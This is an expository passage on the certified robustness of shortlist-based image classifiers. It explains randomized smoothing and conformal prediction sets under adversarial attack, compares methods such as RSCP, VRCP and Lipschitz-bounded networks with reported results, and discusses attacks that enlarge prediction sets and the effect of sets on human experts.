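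A bad shortlist still shrinks this radius. Suppose the selector keeps "cicada" on the list for 70% of the noisy copies, and the second stage picks it for 90% of those. "Cicada" then gets 63% of the votes, which gives a simple radius of 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.5$. If the second stage would have been right on 85% of the copies without a shortlist, the radius would have been 0.52, so the shortlist shrinks it by two thirds.

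Two mistakes would invalidate the certificate. The first is drawing up the shortlist once from the original image and reusing it for all the noisy copies. The attacker could then change the list directly, and the votes would no longer depend only on the noisy copies. The second is certifying the vote but deploying a single run of the pipeline, which has no guarantee.

Chen and colleagues smooth a whole pipeline in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. An ordinary diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so they adapt it to noisy copies. In their best version, the diffusion model first estimates the clean image without using a class label. The classifier then adds more noise to the copy and measures how closely the model's prediction for each class matches that estimate.

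Only the ImageNet results used sift-and-refine, the loss-threshold cut described earlier. These are the shares of the 512 test images from each dataset whose final answer is certified to be correct:

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with sift-and-refine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 32.8% |

The ImageNet column therefore shows that a defence can drop classes internally and still have a certified answer. The column's results can't be compared directly with the 46.6% that Jia and colleagues certified for first place, because they used larger images, on which an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a smaller change per pixel.

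These figures probably understate what smoothing could certify. Chen and colleagues used the simple formula, which treats all votes for wrong classes as votes for one competitor. With many classes this can be very pessimistic, as in the cicada example for $n = 1$. They also used only 1,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image. Even if all 1,000 votes are correct, the lower bound on $p$ is only 99.3%, and the largest possible radius is about 2.5 times the noise level, so no image can have a certified radius above 0.62 at their lowest noise level, 0.25. The larger radii need more noise, which probably explains why accuracy without an attack is 54.4% for the first two ImageNet rows and 43.5% for the last two.

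The same paper proves a guarantee for an ordinary diffusion classifier, without any voting. The errors are averages over random noise, which limits how fast each class's probability can change as the image changes. The resulting radius cannot exceed 0.39. In tests it averaged 0.0002, or 0.156 after Chen and colleagues changed the weights to ignore low noise levels.

This second proof no longer holds if a designer adds a shortlist to the classifier. When a class drops off the list, its probability jumps to zero, however small the change in the image that caused it. The designer would have to smooth the whole system, including the shortlist, to get a new guarantee.

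## Letting the list grow when the model is unsure

A list of ten classes is longer than necessary for an easy photograph and may be too short for a hard one. Split conformal prediction lets the length vary. It uses labelled data to set a threshold for how badly a class must fit before the selector drops it, and the remaining classes form a prediction set. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the correct class. Coverage limits the accuracy of any second stage, just as top-n accuracy does for a fixed list.

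### A threshold from calibration data

The method needs a score for how poorly class $i$ fits an image. A common choice is one minus the class's probability:

$$s(x, i) = 1 - f(x)_i$$

The designer takes $N$ labelled images not used in training, computes the score of each image's correct class, and sorts these scores from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of $1 - \alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the score in position $(N + 1)(1 - \alpha)$, rounded up. The set for a new image contains every class with a score of at most $q$.

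Suppose the designer has 19 calibration images with these made-up scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.72, **0.84**, 0.95

For a target of 90%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.84. The selector therefore keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.16. For the cicada photograph from the first section, it keeps "cicada" (0.46) and "fly" (0.21). If one class had a probability of 0.97, the set would contain only that class, and if four classes had about 0.2 each, it would contain all four.

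The 90% comes from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the 19 others, its correct class's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted from lowest to highest. A score in the first 18 places is no higher than the threshold, and the probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. The argument requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 images is equally likely. It works for any network, because a worse network gets higher calibration scores and therefore larger sets.

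A target of 90% is low for a defence, since the selector may then lose one correct class in ten without any attack. The ten-class list of the ResNet-50v2 described earlier lost only 4.7%. A target of 99% requires at least 99 calibration images. With only 19, the formula would use the 20th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set contains every class.

### How an attack lowers coverage

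An attacked image doesn't come from the same source as the calibration images, so the counting argument no longer applies. After the exclusion attack on the cicada photograph, "cicada" has a probability of 0.15 and a score of 0.85, just above the threshold, so the set becomes fly, dragonfly and lacewing.

As with the loss threshold in sift-and-refine, the selector can drop the correct class even when it ranks high. If an attack gives "fly" a probability of 0.90 and the correct class, "cicada", 0.08, the selector drops "cicada" even though it ranks second.

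Standard projected gradient descent is already an exclusion attack on this selector, so the attacker doesn't need a special loss function. The selector drops the correct class when its probability falls below $1 - q$, and raising the ordinary cross-entropy loss lowers that probability.

Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, ran such an attack on networks without adversarial training, with a coverage target of 90%. On CIFAR-10, coverage fell to 87.8% with an L2 budget of 0.03 and to 87.2% with an L-infinity budget of 0.001. These losses are small, but the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, 0.5 and 8/255, are about 17 and 31 times as large. When the method instead had to predict an interval for the total reward in a simulated game, coverage fell from 87.1% to 74.5% as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.04.

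Li (2026), *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, reports much larger losses in coverage for language models that sort network traffic into five categories. The target coverage was 95%. Li randomly altered features that an attacker controls, such as packet counts and durations, and kept the threshold set on ordinary traffic. Coverage fell to 84.9% on one dataset, 39.0% on another and 9.0% on a third. When the attacker tried 20 alterations and kept the most damaging one, coverage on the third dataset was at most 0.6%. The study did not test images, and Li warns that some of the altered feature values may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

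### Larger sets that withstand every attack within a budget

One repair is to work out how far an attack can raise the correct class's score and to raise the threshold by the same amount. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, do this with randomized smoothing. Their method, RSCP, averages each score over noisy copies of the image and applies the inverse normal function from the previous section:

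$$\tilde{s}(x, i) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[s(x + \eta, i)]\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$ can change $\tilde{s}$ by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$, for the same reason that its effect on a vote share is bounded. The new threshold is therefore the old one plus $\epsilon/\sigma$.

Suppose the averages over noisy copies equal the scores in the cicada example, so the threshold is still 0.84, or 0.99 on the new scale. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.25, the method adds 0.5 to get 1.49, which corresponds to an average score of 0.93. The selector then keeps every class with a probability of at least about 0.07, and the set for the unaltered photograph grows from two insects to four. With a budget of 0.5, it grows to all six. The selector can't detect which images have been attacked, so every image gets the larger set.

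RSCP's proof assumes exact averages, but a computer has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies. Jeary and colleagues explain that this made the original guarantee invalid. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrects the problem with a version called RSCP+, which adds a margin for sampling error and so makes the sets larger still.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) tightens the bound by using the whole distribution of the scores instead of just the average. In the example with a budget of 0.25, "lacewing" has an average probability of 0.10. RSCP uses only the average, so it has to allow for an original image on which that average was 0.22, and it keeps the class. But suppose "lacewing" gets between 0.08 and 0.12 on every possible noisy copy. Noise can produce the same copies from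 either image, only with different frequencies, so the average for the original can't be above 0.12. Since that is less than 0.16, the selector can safely drop "lacewing".

The same paper also considers an attacker who tampers with the calibration data. If someone altered three of the 19 images so that their scores fell from 0.72, 0.84 and 0.95 to almost zero, the 18th smallest score would be 0.52. The selector would then drop "cicada", which scores 0.54, from the list for the unaltered photograph. To prevent this, Zargarbashi and colleagues compute the most cautious threshold that the original data could have given, assuming the attacker changed at most a stated number of images.

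### Bounds from the network itself

Jeary and colleagues avoid noise altogether. Their method, VRCP, uses neural network verification, which is software that calculates limits on a network's outputs for all inputs within a budget. It comes in two versions:

- VRCP-I checks each new image. For every class, it calculates the lowest score that any image within the budget could have, and keeps the class if that score is below the ordinary threshold. The original image is one of those images, so if the correct class was in its set, it is also in the new one.
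- VRCP-C checks the calibration images instead. It replaces each score with the highest one an attack could cause and takes the threshold from these worst-case scores.

Both proofs cover every attack within the budget, for any norm the software supports. Jeary and colleagues compared the methods under projected gradient descent, with a target of 90%. The table gives the coverage and the average number of classes in a set:

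| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes), L2 budget 0.03 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L2 budget 0.02 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), L2 budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 classes | 89.0%, 6.7 classes | 88.6%, 38.2 classes |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 classes | 100%, 100 classes | 100%, 200 classes |
| RSCP+ with transformed scores | 98.3%, 8.4 classes | 92.5%, 26.4 classes | 93.1%, 90.6 classes |
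| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.5 classes | 97.1%, 22.5 classes | 95.8%, 72.5 classes |
| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.0 classes | 98.3%, 23.7 classes | 96.5%, 77.8 classes |

RSCP+ always returned every class, so its sets were useless as shortlists. Transforming its scores helped, but the result depended heavily on which images the researchers used to fit the transformation, and with some choices the sets still contained every class. The coverage in that row may also be slightly overstated. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) notes that an attack designed for smoothed scores is stronger against them than ordinary projected gradient descent.

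VRCP does better, but it still enlarges the sets considerably. On CIFAR-10, plain conformal prediction fell about two points short of its coverage target, and VRCP-I corrected this with sets 2.6 times as large. Its coverage of 98.6% is well above the 90% requested, so many of the extra classes were probably unnecessary against this attack. With the L-infinity budget of 0.001, the sets grew less: VRCP-I reached 94.7% coverage and VRCP-C 93.1%, both with 2.3 classes per set.

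VRCP-C is more practical for a fast selector because it calculates the limits only during calibration, while VRCP-I must calculate them for every new image. This calculation took about half a second per image on CIFAR-10 and seven seconds on CIFAR-100. VRCP-C's sets are only 5% to 13% larger than VRCP-I's.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, get similar limits almost for free by changing the network. They build it so that no class's raw score $z_i$ can change by more than the L2 length of the perturbation. They then use the score

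$$s(x, i) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_i(x) - b)/T}}$$

where $b$ and $T$ are constants. The slope of this curve is never steeper than $1/(4T)$, so an attack with budget $\epsilon$ can raise a score by at most $\epsilon/(4T)$. With $T = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, for example, the threshold rises by 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ it would rise by 1.25, and since no score exceeds 1, every set would contain every class. A larger $T$ makes the rise smaller but also brings the scores of different classes closer together.

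On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, their sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average and had 97.4% coverage. The method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, with 1,024 noisy copies per image, returned all 1,000 classes. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different networks and the second ran on only 500 images, but the first was clearly faster, taking 0.012 seconds per image against 7.9.

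At half a second per class, a set of 111 classes would cut the second stage from 500 seconds to about 55. But if the two papers scale pixel values in the same way, a budget of 0.02 is only about a thirtieth of the average perturbation length that Zhang and Wu's attack needed to fill a network's top five with the closest wrong classes.

A designer who wants smaller sets can keep the plain threshold and find out how far an attack could lower its coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with labelled images that played no part in setting the threshold. They count the images whose correct class would stay below the threshold even with the highest score an attack could give it, and then allow for sampling error. This gives a lower bound on the share of images whose correct class stays in the set under every attack within the budget, which is $R_n$ for a list of varying length. The images must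 be separate because, as Massena and colleagues found, earlier bounds of this kind by Gendler and colleagues and by Zargarbashi and colleagues contained an error similar to overfitting.

### Calibrating on attacked images

Attacking the calibration images before computing their scores takes much less compute. The threshold then rises because the correct classes fit the attacked images less well. If attackers later use the same method at the same strength, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the counting argument holds, but it doesn't hold if they use another method.

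Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and MNIST, aiming for 90% coverage. They attacked the calibration images with a single gradient step and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or 16/255. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for a range of test strengths near the calibration strength, while the prediction sets stayed nearly the same size. Outside that range, coverage fell as the test attacks got stronger. The paper's theory predicts an equally wide range for both calibration strengths, but in the experiments the range was wider at 16/255. The theory is an approximation for small perturbations, which may explain the difference.

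This method can handle larger budgets than the proofs above, but the evidence for it is weaker. Qian and Xing calibrated and tested it with the same single-step attack, and an attacker who takes many small steps can usually do more damage within the same budget. They also report that RSCP failed to maintain coverage on CIFAR-100 under an L-infinity attack at 8/255. That doesn't contradict RSCP's theory, which covers only L2 perturbations up to a chosen length.

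In Li's experiments, calibrating on randomly altered traffic brought coverage back to about 95% when the test traffic was also randomly altered. Li then let the attacker try 20 random alterations, see the model's score for the correct label each time, and keep the worst one. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, coverage fell to about 87.5% for a model based on LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for one based on Qwen3-8B. The attacker had no gradients and did not know the threshold. Each alteration had the same size limit as in calibration, so the whole loss came from choosing the alteration more carefully.

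Li also tested a defence that doesn't depend on the attack method. It removes every feature the attacker can change, directly or indirectly, and classifies the traffic using the rest. The attack then has no effect on the scores, so coverage stays the same. None of 180 attempts changed what the models received, but the models' accuracy on ordinary traffic was 7 to 14 points lower. If an attacker can alter every pixel of an image, this defence has no features left to use. It resembles the patch defences in the previous section, which rely on the parts of an image that a patch doesn't touch.

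### When the set contains almost every class

In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested three conformal prediction methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks without adversarial training and attack budgets common in the field. Two methods faced an L-infinity attack at 8/255, and the third, RSCP, faced an L2 attack at 0.5. Coverage was good for all three, but the prediction sets contained nearly every class. On ordinary images, the average set had 1.03 classes on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100.

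A strong attack on such a network gives one wrong class a probability close to 1 and leaves the correct class with almost none. Suppose the correct class has a probability below 0.00001 for a fifth of the attacked calibration images. To reach 90% coverage, the threshold has to admit classes with even lower probabilities, and most wrong classes will qualify too. The calibration is working correctly, but the network's scores no longer distinguish the correct class well from the wrong ones.

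A selector can have high coverage without being useful. One that ignores the image, returning all the classes 90% of the time and none otherwise, has 90% coverage but doesn't help the second stage choose an answer. Anyone testing a selector has to report set size along with coverage, preferably as the full distribution of sizes, since an average can combine many short sets with some that contain every class.

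Adversarial training makes the sets much smaller. Liu and colleagues compared the standard method with two refinements, TRADES and MART, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Coverage was between 91.7% and 95.3% throughout. The table gives top-1 accuracy under attack and the average set size:

| Training | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Caltech-256 (objects) | CUB-200 (200 kinds of bird) |
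|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.8%, 2.5 classes | 24.9%, 14.3 classes | 43.4%, 23.7 classes | 23.3%, 17.8 classes |
| TRADES | 50.5%, 2.5 classes | 26.3%, 12.2 classes | 43.7%, 22.8 classes | 22.3%, 22.3 classes |
| MART | 48.7%, 3.1 classes | 27.4%, 15.3 classes | 44.6%, 28.9 classes | 24.0%, 25.0 classes |

On CIFAR-100, the correct class ranks first for only about a quarter of the attacked images, but a set of 12 to 15 classes contains it more than 90% of the time. This result is for AutoAttack, which doesn't target the prediction set, so it doesn't guarantee the same coverage against every attack at 8/255.

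The table also shows that top-1 accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a selector. MART has higher top-1 accuracy than standard training on all four datasets, but also larger sets. Liu and colleagues say that TRADES produces larger sets too, but their figures support this only for the bird dataset, where its top-1 accuracy is also lower. On the other three datasets, its sets are slightly smaller than those from standard training.

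They also propose training the network directly to produce small sets. Their method penalises probabilities that are spread over many classes, and it weights each training image by the rank of its correct class. They report substantially smaller sets on all four datasets, which is some evidence that training for the whole list, and not just for first place, can make a better selector.

A selector can also have good overall coverage but often leave out certain classes when they are correct. In Li's tests, calibrating on altered traffic gave about 95% coverage overall, but 48% to 60% for some rare kinds of attack traffic. An attacker could choose one of those kinds. Calibrating a separate threshold for each label raised the lowest class coverage from 48% to 98% on one dataset and from 60% to 94% on another.

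Because the sets can grow, attackers can also target computing time. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues) describes an attack meant to make prediction sets larger. Against a two-step defence, such an attack could make the second stage score hundreds of classes for every image, even if the correct class never leaves the set. A designer can prevent this by capping the set at, say, 50 classes. But the selector then drops the correct class whenever 50 others rank above it, so an attacker can again exclude the correct class, as with a fixed-length list.

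### When a person chooses from the set

A person can replace the second stage. Qian and Xing mention diagnosis by doctors using complex models as one application of conformal prediction. If the system allows only answers from the set, coverage limits the person's accuracy just as it limits a model's. An entomologist who recognises the cicada can't choose it if the list contains only fly, dragonfly and lacewing.

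The harm may be greater than with a model, because a person would often have been right without the system. Suppose an expert identifies 80% of photographs correctly unaided. Given sets with 90% coverage, the expert picks the correct class 92% of the time when the set contains it, for an accuracy of 82.8%. An attack then lowers coverage to 60%. The perturbation is too small for the expert to notice, so unaided accuracy would still be about 80%, but an expert who must choose from the set can't exceed 60%.

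Letting the person answer outside the set removes this limit, but the set can still mislead them, particularly if all its classes look plausible. Experiments with real users and attacked images are needed to find out whether people notice that the right answer is missing, since accuracy on ordinary images can't show this.

Li's intrusion detector accepts a label only if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise passes the traffic to a human analyst. An attacker who wants to avoid the analyst therefore needs a set with a single wrong label. Removing the correct label isn't enough, because an empty set or one with several wrong labels would still raise an alert. Frequent alerts don't prove that an attack is under way, though. Li warns that a threshold calibrated on altered traffic can also send a lot of ordinary traffic to the analysts, so operators need to measure that rate first.
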